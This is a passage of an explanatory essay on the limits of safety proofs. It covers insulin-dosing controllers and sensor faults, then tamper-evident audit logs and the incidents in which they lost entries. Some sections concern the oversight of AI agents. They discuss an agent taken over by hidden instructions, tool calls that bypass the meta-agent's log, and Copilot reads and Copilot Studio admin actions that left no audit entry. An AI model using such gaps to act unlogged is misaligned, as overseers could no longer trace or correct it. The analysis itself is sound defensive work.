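In *Glycemic Safety Tube* (May 2026), Singh, Basu and colleagues presented a controller and a theorem that it always keeps glucose in the safe range. The theorem applies to every patient whose body falls within stated limits, and nobody has to enter meals into the controller.

The proof is about the Bergman minimal model, which describes a patient with three equations. A dot over a letter means its rate of change:

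Ġ = −S_G·G − X·(G + G_b) + D

Ẋ = −P₂·X + P₃·I

İ = −n·(I + I_b) + u/V

G is how far glucose is above the patient's resting level, G_b. In the first equation, glucose drifts back towards the resting level on its own, insulin removes more of it, and meals add it at a rate D. X is how strongly insulin is acting. In the second equation, X builds up when there is extra insulin in the blood, I, and fades otherwise. In the third, the body clears insulin and the pump adds it at a rate u. I_b is the resting level of insulin, V is the volume the insulin spreads through, and S_G, P₂, P₃ and n differ between patients.

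The theorem has these premises:

- S_G, P₂, P₃ and n lie within known ranges.
- Meals never add glucose faster than a known limit D̄, and D is never negative.
- No sensor measures X or I, so the controller estimates them. Its estimates are wrong by at most Δ_X and Δ_I.
- Glucose starts in the safe range, and the estimates of X and I start close enough to the controller's targets.
- Six inequalities, the *feasibility conditions*, hold.

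The controller first sets a target for insulin action, X. This target is zero when glucose is in the lower half of the safe range and rises to a maximum, κ₁, at the upper limit. If X is below its target, the controller sets a target for insulin in the blood, and if blood insulin is below that target, it runs the pump. The feasibility conditions guarantee that each quantity can rise and fall fast enough.

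| Quantity | Condition for moving one way | Condition for moving the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | At the upper limit, insulin removes glucose faster than the largest meal adds it | At the lower limit, the body's own recovery outpaces any leftover insulin |
| Insulin action | It can build up as fast as its target rises | It fades as fast as its target falls |
| Insulin in the blood | The pump is strong enough to raise it in time | The body clears it in time when the pump is off |

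Singh and colleagues' main simulated patient has a resting level of 80 mg/dL and a safe range of 70 to 180. For that patient, the two glucose conditions come to

180 × (κ₁ − p_X − Δ_X) > D̄

10 × S_G > 70 × (p_X + Δ_X)

where p_X is how far insulin action may stray from its target.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time at some moment. It can't be falling at that moment, or it would have been above 180 just before. But at 180 the controller's target for insulin action is at its maximum, and by the first inequality, glucose must then be falling. So glucose never reaches 180. The same argument, with the second inequality, shows that it never reaches 70. By the theorem, glucose stays in the range forever and the pump never exceeds its maximum rate.

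### Whether the published numbers meet the conditions

Singh and colleagues give no values for κ₁, p_X, the estimation errors or the largest meal, so a reader can't check the six inequalities directly. They say they verified the theorem's conditions in a simulation, but they describe glucose and the pump rate staying within their limits, which is the theorem's conclusion rather than its premises.

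The numbers they do give allow a partial check. Their average patient has S_G = 0.028 per minute. The second inequality then becomes 0.28 > 70 × (p_X + Δ_X), so p_X + Δ_X must be below 0.004 per minute. For a patient whose S_G is 30% lower, which their tests include, the limit drops to 0.0028 per minute.

This has consequences for meals. The condition that insulin action must fade fast enough implies that its target can never change faster than P₂ × p_X. With P₂ = 0.025, that is less than

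0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 per minute, each minute

In the simulation, a 70-gram lunch raised glucose to about 167 mg/dL, or 87 above the resting level. To hold glucose there in the model, a meal must add at least 0.028 × 87 ≈ 2.4 mg/dL a minute, even if insulin does nothing. By the first inequality, κ₁ must therefore be more than 2.4/180, or about 0.0135. The target rises from zero to κ₁ as glucose climbs from 125 to 180, and this rise takes at least 0.0135/0.0001 = 135 minutes at the permitted speed.

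After a large meal, glucose can climb that far in under an hour, so the conditions seem to rule out many ordinary meals, and the theorem guarantees nothing for those. This rough calculation doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The conditions are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary, so the controller could perform well at meals the theorem doesn't cover.

### Three standard deviations as a certain limit

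The limits on estimation error come from a Kalman filter, a program that combines a model's prediction with each new reading and keeps track of how uncertain the result should be. Singh and colleagues take three standard deviations of that uncertainty as the largest possible error. They want "hard guarantees rather than probabilistic assumptions", but three standard deviations is a probabilistic limit. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them are larger. With a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, that comes to

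0.0027 × 288 ≈ 0.8

large errors a day for each estimated quantity. They would tend to come in clusters, because successive errors are related. The theorem covers all future time, so its premise fails at the first one.

The standard deviation may also be wrong. The filter calculates it mainly from a model of the patient and an assumed level of sensor noise. The filter uses an average patient's parameters, and its predictions leave out meals. If a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low for a week, the standard deviation hardly changes, because the calculation doesn't compare the sensor's readings with the patient's actual blood sugar.

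A bigger gap is that the theorem in effect assumes perfect readings of glucose, the one quantity the sensor measures. Singh and colleagues calculate a limit for the error in glucose, Δ_G, but it doesn't appear in any of the six conditions. The controller's first stage uses the true glucose, even though they point out that only a noisy reading is available in practice.

The design tolerates some sensor error, though this margin isn't part of the proof. Its target for insulin action is zero at any glucose below 125 mg/dL, so if a patient's true glucose were 70, the sensor would have to read more than 55 mg/dL too high before the controller called for insulin.

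### What the model of the patient leaves out

Because D is never negative, outside influences in the model can only raise glucose, but exercise lowers it. At 70 mg/dL, with no insulin still acting, the average patient's glucose in the model rises by 0.28 mg/dL a minute, or about 17 mg/dL an hour. Exercise can easily lower glucose faster than that, and then the argument at the lower limit fails. This is the broader form of the closed-world error, because the proof assumes that only meals can disturb a patient's glucose.

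The model also puts insulin straight into the blood, whereas a pump injects it under the skin, where absorption takes time. Sensor readings also lag behind actual blood sugar. Singh and colleagues list modeling both delays as future work.

Their tests show how much these omissions matter. They ran 300 three-day simulations on the three-equation model, varying the patients' parameters, the meals or both, and glucose stayed in range throughout. It also stayed in range for a simulated patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the average one. With an older type of controller, that patient's glucose was below 70 for 34.64% of the time.

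They then moved the controller, without adjusting it, to a more realistic simulator with 13 equations and six virtual patients. On days with three meals, glucose was above 180 for 6.6% of the time on average and never below 70. This is a good clinical result, since the usual goal is to be in range at least 70% of the time. But the theorem's conclusion, that glucose never goes above 180, did not hold in the simulator. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that extending the theorem to the larger model is an open problem. In Li and colleagues' terms, the abstract guarantee held but the operational one failed, even though the simulated patients didn't exercise.

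### Sensors that read wrongly for days

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 is a glucose sensor worn on the arm. In November 2025, Abbott announced that a fault on one production line could cause some of these sensors to give readings that were too low (Abbott, 2025). The line had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used.

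By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, put the recall in its most serious class. Abbott had earlier described 736 severe events and the seven deaths, none of them in the US, as "potentially associated" with the fault, so the sensors may not have caused every case.

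An earlier, smaller recall in 2024 was for the opposite error. Abbott (2024) found that a small number of Libre 3 sensors, from three lots in the US, could read too high. The FDA gave this recall its most serious classification too (*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor Recall*). ACP's *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024) mentions two reported injuries.

The two errors push doses in opposite directions:

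| Error | Effect on treatment | Danger | Example with the simple dosing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too low | The patient skips or delays insulin, or eats sugar unnecessarily | Glucose stays high | True 200, reading 110: no insulin, glucose stays at 200 |
| Reading too high | The patient takes insulin without needing it | Glucose falls too low | True 140, reading 200: a dose for a fall of 90, glucose ends at 50 |

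The notices are about sensors and the treatment decisions people make from their readings. Nothing in them suggests that a verified controller was involved, but both faults violate the kind of assumption such a controller needs. The FDA warns of low readings "over an extended period", and a controller that averages out random noise would not correct such a persistent error.

The reported injuries also suggest that low sensor readings, which can lead to weeks of too little insulin, can't be treated as harmless. The simple dosing rule tolerates low readings better than high ones, and designers of insulin systems usually put most effort into preventing low glucose because it kills faster than high glucose. Yet the low-reading fault has far more reported injuries. It also affected many more sensors, so the totals are weak evidence of which error is worse for any one person.

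### Proofs about true glucose in GlucOS

GlucOS, an iPhone app by Venugopalan and colleagues, explicitly includes the sensor's error in its proofs. Users can choose any dosing model, including a neural network, and the design assumes that this model may be bad or even malicious. A much simpler model, which reacts only to current measurements, calculates its own dose. The chosen model can give insulin ahead of the simpler one, but 25 lines of verified code limit this advance to about three hours' worth of the person's background insulin needs.

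In simulations with 21 virtual patients, Venugopalan and colleagues tested a dosing model that gave ten times the right amount of insulin. The patients spent no time in the safe range without the limit and 78.22% of the time there with it, compared with 88.44% under correct dosing.

The verification covered 31 properties of eight functions and exposed nine bugs, none of them in the core dosing algorithms. Most involved invalid values, such as a negative dose or a delivery that ended before it began. The app is written in Swift and the proofs are in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and no tool translates between them. The researchers therefore copied the Swift code into Dafny by hand, line by line, and the proofs strictly apply only to that copy. They ran the same kinds of tests on both versions.

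The app has no access to the patient's true glucose, so they reasoned about it using *ghost variables*, which exist only in the proof. They linked these to the real readings by assuming that the sensor is within 10% of the true value and that the pump delivers within 1% of the dose it records. This is a clear improvement on the Glycemic Safety Tube theorem, because anyone can check the 10% figure against data.

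The data don't support this limit as a maximum. GlucOS works with Dexcom's G6 and G7 sensors, and Venugopalan and colleagues cite *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults* (Garg, Kipnes and colleagues, 2022) for the limit. *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes* reports a G7 study of 316 adults in which the average error was 8.2% for sensors on the arm and 9.1% on the abdomen. On the arm, 89.6% of readings were within 15% of the laboratory value, or within 15 mg/dL when glucose was 100 or below, so more than one in ten were off by more than that. About 1.2% were off by over 30% (or 30 mg/dL), which would be three or four readings a day.

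So 10% is much closer to the typical error than to the largest one. Accuracy also depends on who wears the sensor. In *Accuracy and impact on quality of life of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of children with a disorder that causes low blood sugar, the G6's average error was 13.1%.

### Comparing predicted and observed glucose

The simple model in GlucOS depends on an estimate of how strongly the user responds to insulin, and that changes. During exercise the body uses glucose without needing insulin, and if the pump's tube hits a vein, the insulin acts much faster than usual. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore added a check that they call the *biological invariant*. Every five minutes, the app calculates how far glucose should have fallen over the past half hour, given the insulin in the body, and compares that with the sensor:

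actual fall − calculated fall ≤ 30 mg/dL

If the difference is larger, the app stops giving insulin.

They looked at how often this happened to one user, whom they call Bob, over 90 days in 2024. The check failed 9.0% of the time. It failed for 30 minutes or longer 49 times, about once every two days, and the longest failure lasted 65 minutes. They went through one week of the data by hand and found that exercise had caused all five failures that week.

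Bob is only one person, and his glucose was unusually well controlled. Even so, 9.0% is a lot for a departure from the conditions the dosing model was built for. It shows that the assumption that the patient responds as expected fails in normal life, sometimes several times a week. Simulations would not have revealed this, because existing simulators don't let a virtual patient's physiology change. Venugopalan and colleagues couldn't test the check in a simulator for the same reason.

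The check can miss a patient who responds to insulin more strongly than assumed. Ignoring sensor error, if the response is 1.5 times as strong, blood sugar falls 50% further than calculated. The extra fall exceeds 30 mg/dL only if the calculated fall was more than 60 mg/dL in half an hour. The correction from 250 mg/dL in the earlier example is spread over several hours, so it could pass the check at every step. GlucOS would then rely on its ordinary dose-by-dose adjustments to prevent low blood sugar.

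Sensor error makes the comparison harder. Suppose the sensor reads 160 at both ends of the half hour. If each reading can be 10% off, true glucose may have fallen or risen by as much as 32 mg/dL. That is more than the threshold of 30, so the check must risk either false alarms or missed violations. The paper's formula is cautious and uses roughly the largest fall the readings allow. A pass then means that the true fall was acceptable, provided the error limits hold, but a failure can be a false alarm. The paper's text reverses this and treats every failure as a real violation. If the app uses the formula as printed, some of the failures in Bob's 9.0% may have been false alarms.

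The check mostly misses a steady sensor error because it examines only the change between two readings. If every reading is 60 mg/dL too low, that change is still correct. The app also takes no action when glucose turns out higher than calculated. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that the user may have eaten and that high glucose poses no immediate threat. Both points are fair, but a sensor with a fault like that of the recalled Libre 3 could still keep a user short of insulin without triggering this check.

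### Why stopping insulin is not always safe

Stopping was a reasonable response to most problems with the opioid pump, but an insulin pump can't stop for long because the patient's body makes no insulin of its own. If the patient's glucose is already high and little of the earlier insulin is still active, stopping makes things worse.

If the check passes again within two hours, GlucOS resumes automatic dosing. Otherwise the app alerts the user and hands over control, and the pump gives only the minimum insulin the body needs. But a failed check shows only that the sensor and the calculation disagree. Withholding insulin is right if exercise is the cause, but if the sensor is drifting downwards and the patient is fine, the app withholds insulin that the patient needs.

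A bug in the pump's driver could also stop a user from cancelling a dose. Suppose a user types in 20 units instead of 2, sees the mistake and presses cancel. The driver, about 14,500 lines of complicated code, has to turn that into a message to the pump. Venugopalan and colleagues put a small guard between the driver and the pump to compare each message with the command the app issued. If the driver has added, changed or dropped a command, the guard blocks all further messages and the user takes over.

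Blocking works well against an extra dose, but if the missing message is the cancellation, blocking won't stop the pump from delivering the rest of the overdose. Venugopalan and colleagues had wanted the guard never to control the pump, so that the trusted code would stay small, but they made an exception here and had the guard send the cancellation itself. To test the guard, they attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands. The guard detected every case.

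The cancellation still has to reach the pump over a wireless link. Over eleven months of Bob's use, 2.1% of the app's five-minute cycles failed because of trouble communicating with the pump. If a cancellation fails this way and nobody can get through to the pump in time, the pump completes the dose and the user has to eat sugar to compensate.

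## Audit logs: what a tamper-evident record does not show

If an insulin pump delivers a dose that the user cancelled, someone will look in the *audit log* to find out what the user pressed, what the phone sent and what the pump did. An audit log is a list of actions that a system records so that people can check them later. Hospitals log who opened which patient's record, and companies log who signed in and which files they read.

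Engineers can make a log *tamper-evident*, which means that anyone who changes an old entry leaves a trace that others can find. The mathematics behind this is good, but it doesn't support the conclusion that something didn't happen because the log has no entry for it. People often use logs to draw that conclusion, for example to establish that nobody outside the ward opened a file. This is a closed-world inference, like reading an empty allergy list as "no allergies".

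### A hash chain with three entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short number, which works as a fingerprint of the data. In a *hash chain*, the logger calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

A hypothetical pump logs three doses, of 4, 3 and 2 units. Starting from 1, a toy hash function calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the dose, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. Later, someone changes the second dose to 1 unit.

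| Entry | Original dose | Original fingerprint | Dose after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 × 1 + 4 = 11 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 × 11 + 3 = 80 | 1 | 7 × 11 + 1 = 78 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 × 80 + 2 = 562, remainder 57 | 2 | 7 × 78 + 2 = 548, remainder 43 |

A pharmacist who noted the last fingerprint, 57, can recalculate the chain, get 43, and know that someone has changed an entry. That one number is enough to check all three entries, because each fingerprint depends on everything before it.

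The forger can defeat the toy function easily by also changing the third dose to 16 units, which makes the last fingerprint 57 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

The pharmacist's note matters as much as the hash function. If the only copy of the fingerprints is on the hospital's own computer, a forger who can change the dose can also replace the fingerprints 80 and 57 with 78 and 43, and the chain will still be consistent.

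### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain means going through every entry, which is slow if there are millions. A *Merkle tree* combines the fingerprints in pairs instead. For three entries:

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃)

d = H(a, b)

root = H(d, c)

Like the last fingerprint in the chain, the root changes if any entry changes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021), a standard for public logs, defines two kinds of short proof that such a tree makes possible.

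An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that e₂ is there, the operator supplies a and c. The reader calculates b from the entry, then d, then the root, and compares that root with the one the operator signed. For a log of 65 million entries, the operator supplies at most 26 fingerprints, or 832 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved d, the root when the log had two entries. The operator now supplies c, and the reader checks that H(d, c) is the new root. If it is, the first two entries have not changed.

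An operator can prove what a tamper-evident log contains, but can't use it to prove that an event missing from the log never happened, because the proofs start from entries that somebody made.

### Four properties of a log

People who say that they trust a log may have any of four things in mind.

| Property | What the mathematics contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Entries are unaltered | It exposes any change to entries that an earlier summary covers | Somebody outside the operator's control kept that summary, and the hash function is secure |
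| Entries are true | Nothing | Sensors, clocks and user identities are right, and the software describes each action correctly |
| Every event has an entry | It exposes the removal of entries that an earlier summary covers, but not entries that nobody made | Every action passes through the logger, each write reaches the disk, and nobody can cut off the newest entries unnoticed |
| Every reader sees the same log | It lets readers prove that two versions conflict | Readers compare their summaries |

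A log's entries can be unaltered and still be wrong about what happened, who did it and when. If a pump's tube has come loose, the entry "4 units" is false because the full dose did not reach the patient. If a nurse uses a colleague's password, the entry names the wrong person, and if the clock is wrong, the entry gives the wrong time.

A missing entry can have several causes. A nurse may give a dose by syringe, which the pump's logger cannot detect. An operating system often holds new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a power cut can erase entries that the program treated as saved. Someone can also delete the newest entries. In the example, removing the third dose's entry leaves a valid two-entry chain that ends in 80, and only someone who already had the number 57 can tell that anything is missing.

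A dishonest operator could keep two chains, one with doses of 4, 3 and 2 to show the patient, and another with doses of 4, 1 and 2 to show an inspector. Each chain would pass every check that a single reader can make.

A missing entry shows that an event did not happen only if the log is known to record every event of that kind. The pump's log may include every dose the pump gave but no doses given by syringe.

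### Making the action wait for the entry

The most dependable way to get a complete log is to block any action that can't be logged. Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and keys for other software, does this. HashiCorp's *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket* describes an example in which Vault stopped accepting requests because it couldn't write to its only audit log. A message was too long for the channel that carries entries to the operating system's log. Blocking requests protects the record but makes the service unavailable, which is why many designers let actions proceed when logging fails.

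Certificate Transparency, described in the Laurie standard, applies the idea to the whole web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. Authorities submit certificates to public logs so that a website's real owner can find out if an authority has issued one to an impostor. Each log returns a signed receipt, and browsers that enforce the scheme reject certificates without enough receipts. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use, which makes the logs nearly complete, like the hospital's register of chemotherapy prescribers.

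A log's receipt for a certificate is only a promise to add it later. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025. In six of them, the largest group, a log issued receipts for certificates and never added them, and all six were fatal to the log. In five more, the log added certificates later than promised. Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored a new root that includes the certificate. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of losing certificates it had issued receipts for.

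Even when a certificate is in the log, monitors can't check it if they can't read the entry. For at least a day in September 2025, two logs run by DigiCert rejected most requests to read entries but kept accepting certificates. Ayer (2025), in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*, estimated that the logs had issued tens of millions of receipts for certificates that no monitor could inspect.

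### Agentic Redux

AI agents that spend money or change records need logs too. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents a design called Agentic Redux, with a proof about its logs. Each agent sees only its own part of the data and can only propose changes. Only a central program, the *meta-agent*, can change the shared data, and it checks every proposal against a list of rules.

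Sterling's example of why this helps is a $100,000 budget from which one agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget alone, so two independent agents could approve both and spend $105,000. The meta-agent sees both proposals and rejects whichever comes second.

Sterling proves that if the starting data obey the rules, every later state does too, whatever the language models and tools return, even if an agent hallucinates or an attacker takes it over with hidden instructions. Sterling also proves that each decision of the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the log, that no other step adds any, and that the program never modifies an entry. Rejected proposals also get an entry, which includes the reason for the rejection.

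This strong result justifies a local closed-world assumption. If the log contains no approval of a purchase, the meta-agent didn't approve one. But the presence or absence of an approval doesn't establish whether a purchase took place, for three reasons.

First, the log does not show whether outside information was recorded correctly. One of Sterling's two applications decides when to publish details of a software vulnerability, and one rule forbids publication until the software's maintainers have released a fix, with some exceptions. The meta-agent relies on a recorded signal to determine whether the fix is out. If the surrounding software, or *harness*, wrongly records that it is, and the other conditions hold, the meta-agent approves publication. Attackers then learn of an unfixed flaw, while the log shows a correct decision with every rule satisfied. Sterling states that the harness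 is responsible for recording such signals accurately and that the proof does not cover this.

Agents may also call tools before they propose anything. Under the theorem, only decisions add entries, so these calls are not logged. This is harmless if a tool only looks something up. But if it can send an email or place an order, the agent can affect the world without asking the meta-agent, and the log will still be complete in the theorem's sense.

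The remaining gap is storage. The theorem describes a program's steps, so it doesn't cover a disk that loses data or an administrator who edits the file with another tool. A hash chain would expose the edit if someone elsewhere kept copies of the hashes.

Sterling acknowledges most of this, warns that "real world software is buggy", and recommends wrapping each agent in a separate layer that checks for the behaviour the proof rules out.

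### A signed total that is out of date

In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) gives an example in which a supervisor's signed record shows 2 while spending has reached 8. This can happen even if the signature is genuine, nobody altered the number, and nobody broke any rules.

Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 10 has spent 8, but the signed record shows only 2. The agent then asks to spend another 5. A supervisor who relies on the signed figure will approve the request because it brings the recorded total to 7, even though the actual total would be 13. A later auditor who relies on the same figure will agree with the approval.

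The record is incomplete if read as a list of spending, and false if read as a statement of the current total. Checking the signature would not reveal either problem, because it covers only the number and the signer.

Gopinath's paper gives a partly computer-checked proof that a hierarchy of components satisfies an overall specification if each component meets its local obligations. It treats the link between recorded commitments and events outside the system as a separate obligation for whoever deploys the system. This makes the assumption explicit, which most logging products don't do, but the deployer still has to establish that it holds.

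### Three failures in certificate logs

Public certificate logs have failed in ways that separate the four properties neatly, and their operators have to explain themselves in public.

Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log, lost the first property. On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitoring program calculated the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries, which didn't match the root DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) recounts how Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. He calculated that entry's correct fingerprint, then flipped one bit at a time until the result fitted the tree. A single bit had changed before DigiCert signed the root. In a post to the industry's mailing list, Ayer suggested that the most likely cause was a cosmic ray or something similar.

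Nobody could repair the log because the mathematics worked as intended. DigiCert would have had to find data that matched the damaged fingerprint, which nobody can do, or publish a corrected root that contradicted the signed one. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log and said there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Web users noticed nothing, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. The check showed that something was wrong, but it took a person with a theory about how the bits had changed to distinguish an accident from a forgery.

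In Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log, some entries were unaltered but had the wrong time. The incident report, *Oak 2022* (Let's Encrypt, 2022), describes a repair in December 2021 that restored missing rows in a database. If a newer row for the same certificate already existed, the repair program didn't recognise the original as missing and skipped it. The problem was discovered more than three months later, when someone emailed the mailing list about it. No inclusion proof could have revealed the error, because the proof would have been valid for the entry with the wrong time.

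A log run by the security company Venafi lost the fourth property. In the mailing-list thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), Steve Topletz of Venafi reported that an outage at Amazon had triggered an automatic restore from stored data. The log then published signed roots that could not all belong to one growing log. Venafi used the records of its load balancer, the machine that passes requests to the log's servers, to confirm that it had lost no certificates.

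### Microsoft's lost security logs

Most logging failures are simpler ones in which no record of an event survives. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its customers use to detect intruders, including records of who had signed in through Entra, its identity service.

Microsoft began losing some customers' security logs at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to the company review quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and needed another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround. For some services, the gaps in the logs continued until 3 October.

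The longest extract from the review is in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, and it explains the mechanism:

1. Microsoft changed its logging service to fix a problem with a limit.
2. If the service told a logging program to change its upload address several times in quick succession during an upload, parts of the program could end up waiting for each other forever.
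3. The program stopped uploading but kept collecting entries and saving them on its own machine.
4. When that storage filled up, new entries overwrote the oldest ones.
5. A restart cleared the blockage, and the program uploaded whatever was left.

As far as anyone knows, the entries that arrived were unaltered and true, but the logs were incomplete. An investigator who searched for a suspicious sign-in on 4 September and found none could have concluded that no intruder had signed in. The bug also kept some alerts from going off, because customers had set them to trigger when certain entries appeared.

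Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost log data and had not been told. Those two had no reason to doubt the closed-world assumption that anything missing from their logs had not happened.

### Files that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a company's files. Normally, the audit log shows which file Copilot opened and for whom. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio found that if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still summarised it but the file did not appear in the log. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents that way without the log showing which ones.

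Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman noticed the log entries were unreliable while trying to trigger them to test another product, so ordinary users had probably caused the same gaps by accident. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers.

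Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap a little differently, as an entry for the conversation that lacked the file's name. This is worse for anyone checking the log, because the number of entries looks right and only a reader who knows that the answer drew on a file will notice the empty field. The article reports that repeating the request after the fix produced an entry with the file details.

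The log was incomplete here as well, although no data was lost or overwritten. Whether the logger received a file's name depended on how Copilot presented its answer, so the action didn't always pass through the logger. Microsoft states in its documentation that the system logs Copilot activities automatically, which an administrator could reasonably read as a claim that the log is complete.

A related gap appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative action left no entry in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These were changing how users sign in, changing the settings for the separate conversation log, sharing an agent and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could therefore have removed the sign-in requirement,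 switched off the conversation log, published the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, all without leaving an entry in the audit log.

Microsoft fixed all four in October 2025. By November, two had stopped working reliably again. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

### When the system carries on without its log

Vault stops if it can't write its log. Most systems carry on, and several cases from 2026 show what they lose.

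The certificate authority Certainly (2026) reported that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their audit entries. All but one of the affected certificates came from a capacity test on 1 and 2 April, when Certainly issued 280 to 360 certificates a second and the channel to the operating system's log couldn't keep up. The same kind of channel blocked Vault, but Certainly's software kept issuing certificates. By the time Certainly found the gap during its annual audit, every affected certificate had expired.

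On 19 May, GitLab, which hosts software projects, deliberately dropped audit entries it was due to send to customers. A surge of the jobs that send these entries was filling the memory of a queue that other services also needed, and the same problem had caused a serious outage a week before. Postponing the jobs seems to have made matters worse, because they kept rejoining the queue. Engineers then discarded them, for all customers, for about three hours. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2026) calls this the right decision, and for the service it probably was. But a security team that assumed its company's stream was complete would have been wrong about those three hours.

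On 24 November, CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI work, announced that it was failing to keep some audit records in two of its regions. The notice, copied in Pingoru's *CoreWeave* (2026), mentions changes to resources and permissions, which are among the things an investigator would most want to trace after a break-in.

A log can also lose entries years after they were recorded. In August 2026, staff at Nottingham University Hospitals ran copying instructions without changing one setting and overwrote an old maternity records system. Heaton (2026), in *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence*, reports that the hospital trust recovered the clinical notes and test results but not the full history of who had viewed them between 2011 and 2022. The trust says that in most cases it may be unable to confirm whether a particular person looked at a particular record. It is right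 to treat a missing entry in a log with known gaps as unknown, even though it may never be able to answer a patient who asks who viewed their record.

### Checks for missing entries

In all of these cases except GitLab's, where engineers deliberately discarded the entries, the gap began without the operator's knowledge. Five checks can reveal such gaps sooner, and each catches different failures.

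Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries if the program that creates each entry gives it the next number. If entry 5,000 is followed by entry 9,000, then 3,999 are missing. This numbering would have shown Microsoft's customers how many entries they had lost to overwriting, and it could also have shown how many were missing at Certainly and GitLab. The program has to number entries before they go into any queue or temporary storage, because a central server that numbers them on arrival will number the surviving entries consecutively and leave no gap. A hash chain has the same weakness if the server builds it. Sequence numbers would have missed the Copilot gaps because the software never created those entries, so it would not have used any numbers for them.

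With **heartbeat entries**, the system writes to the log at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so silence indicates a fault. With one heartbeat a minute, Microsoft could have noticed the stuck uploads within minutes instead of days, provided the heartbeats used the same upload path as the other entries. The rest of the program was working normally, so heartbeats sent by another route would have kept arriving throughout. In January 2026, a feed at the security company WatchGuard also partly failed, silently, for more than two days. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) traces the fault to one background task, so only a heartbeat that passed through that task would have stopped.

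Heartbeats also limit how much someone can cut off the end of a log before a reader notices, but they're poor at catching brief or scattered losses. Certainly was working fast enough to issue 5,868 certificates in about 20 seconds, so a loss of that size could easily have fallen between heartbeats sent once a minute.

**Planted test events** are harmless actions that someone performs to check whether they leave the log entries they should. Datadog's researchers found the Copilot Studio gaps this way. They changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of logged actions. When they repeated the test after the fix, they found that two of the gaps had returned. Korman's discovery came from much the same procedure. The method covers only the actions the tester tries. A test that asked Copilot for an ordinary summary would have passed every time, because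 the gap Korman found appeared only when the user asked Copilot not to include a link.

Comparing an audit log with an independent record can reveal missing entries. The certificate authority Certainly could compare the certificates it had issued with its audit entries, and Venafi had its load balancer's records. Microsoft's lost entries included some for a service that signs software, and it billed customers too little as a result. A customer who counted its own signatures could have found the discrepancy. Office 365 for IT Pros found a second record of each Copilot conversation in the user's mailbox, and that record now includes the files consulted. Two records are a useful check only if different components write them, since one faulty component can leave the same gap in both.

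This is also the only one of the five that can generally expose a false entry. If the pump's log shows that a patient received 10 units but the cartridge is missing 20, one of the two figures is wrong.

Readers can exchange summaries of a log by comparing the size and signed root that each of them has seen. If two roots for the same size differ, the signatures prove that the operator has shown people different logs. Readers could have found the conflict between Venafi's roots this way. After Ayer reported the problem with Yeti 2022, Google's team confirmed that it had seen problems too, which ruled out a fault in Ayer's copy. Comparing summaries also exposes a log that has lost its newest entries, as long as one reader saved a summary from before the loss. It would not have revealed the missing entries at Microsoft, because they never reached a log that anyone could read.

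## Finding and testing assumptions before deployment

Sequence numbers and planted test events expose a gap in a log only once the log is in use. Engineers can catch many false assumptions earlier, at a desk or on a test bench, if someone has written the assumptions down, but published research suggests that people often don't do this.

### Assumptions stated in 104 papers

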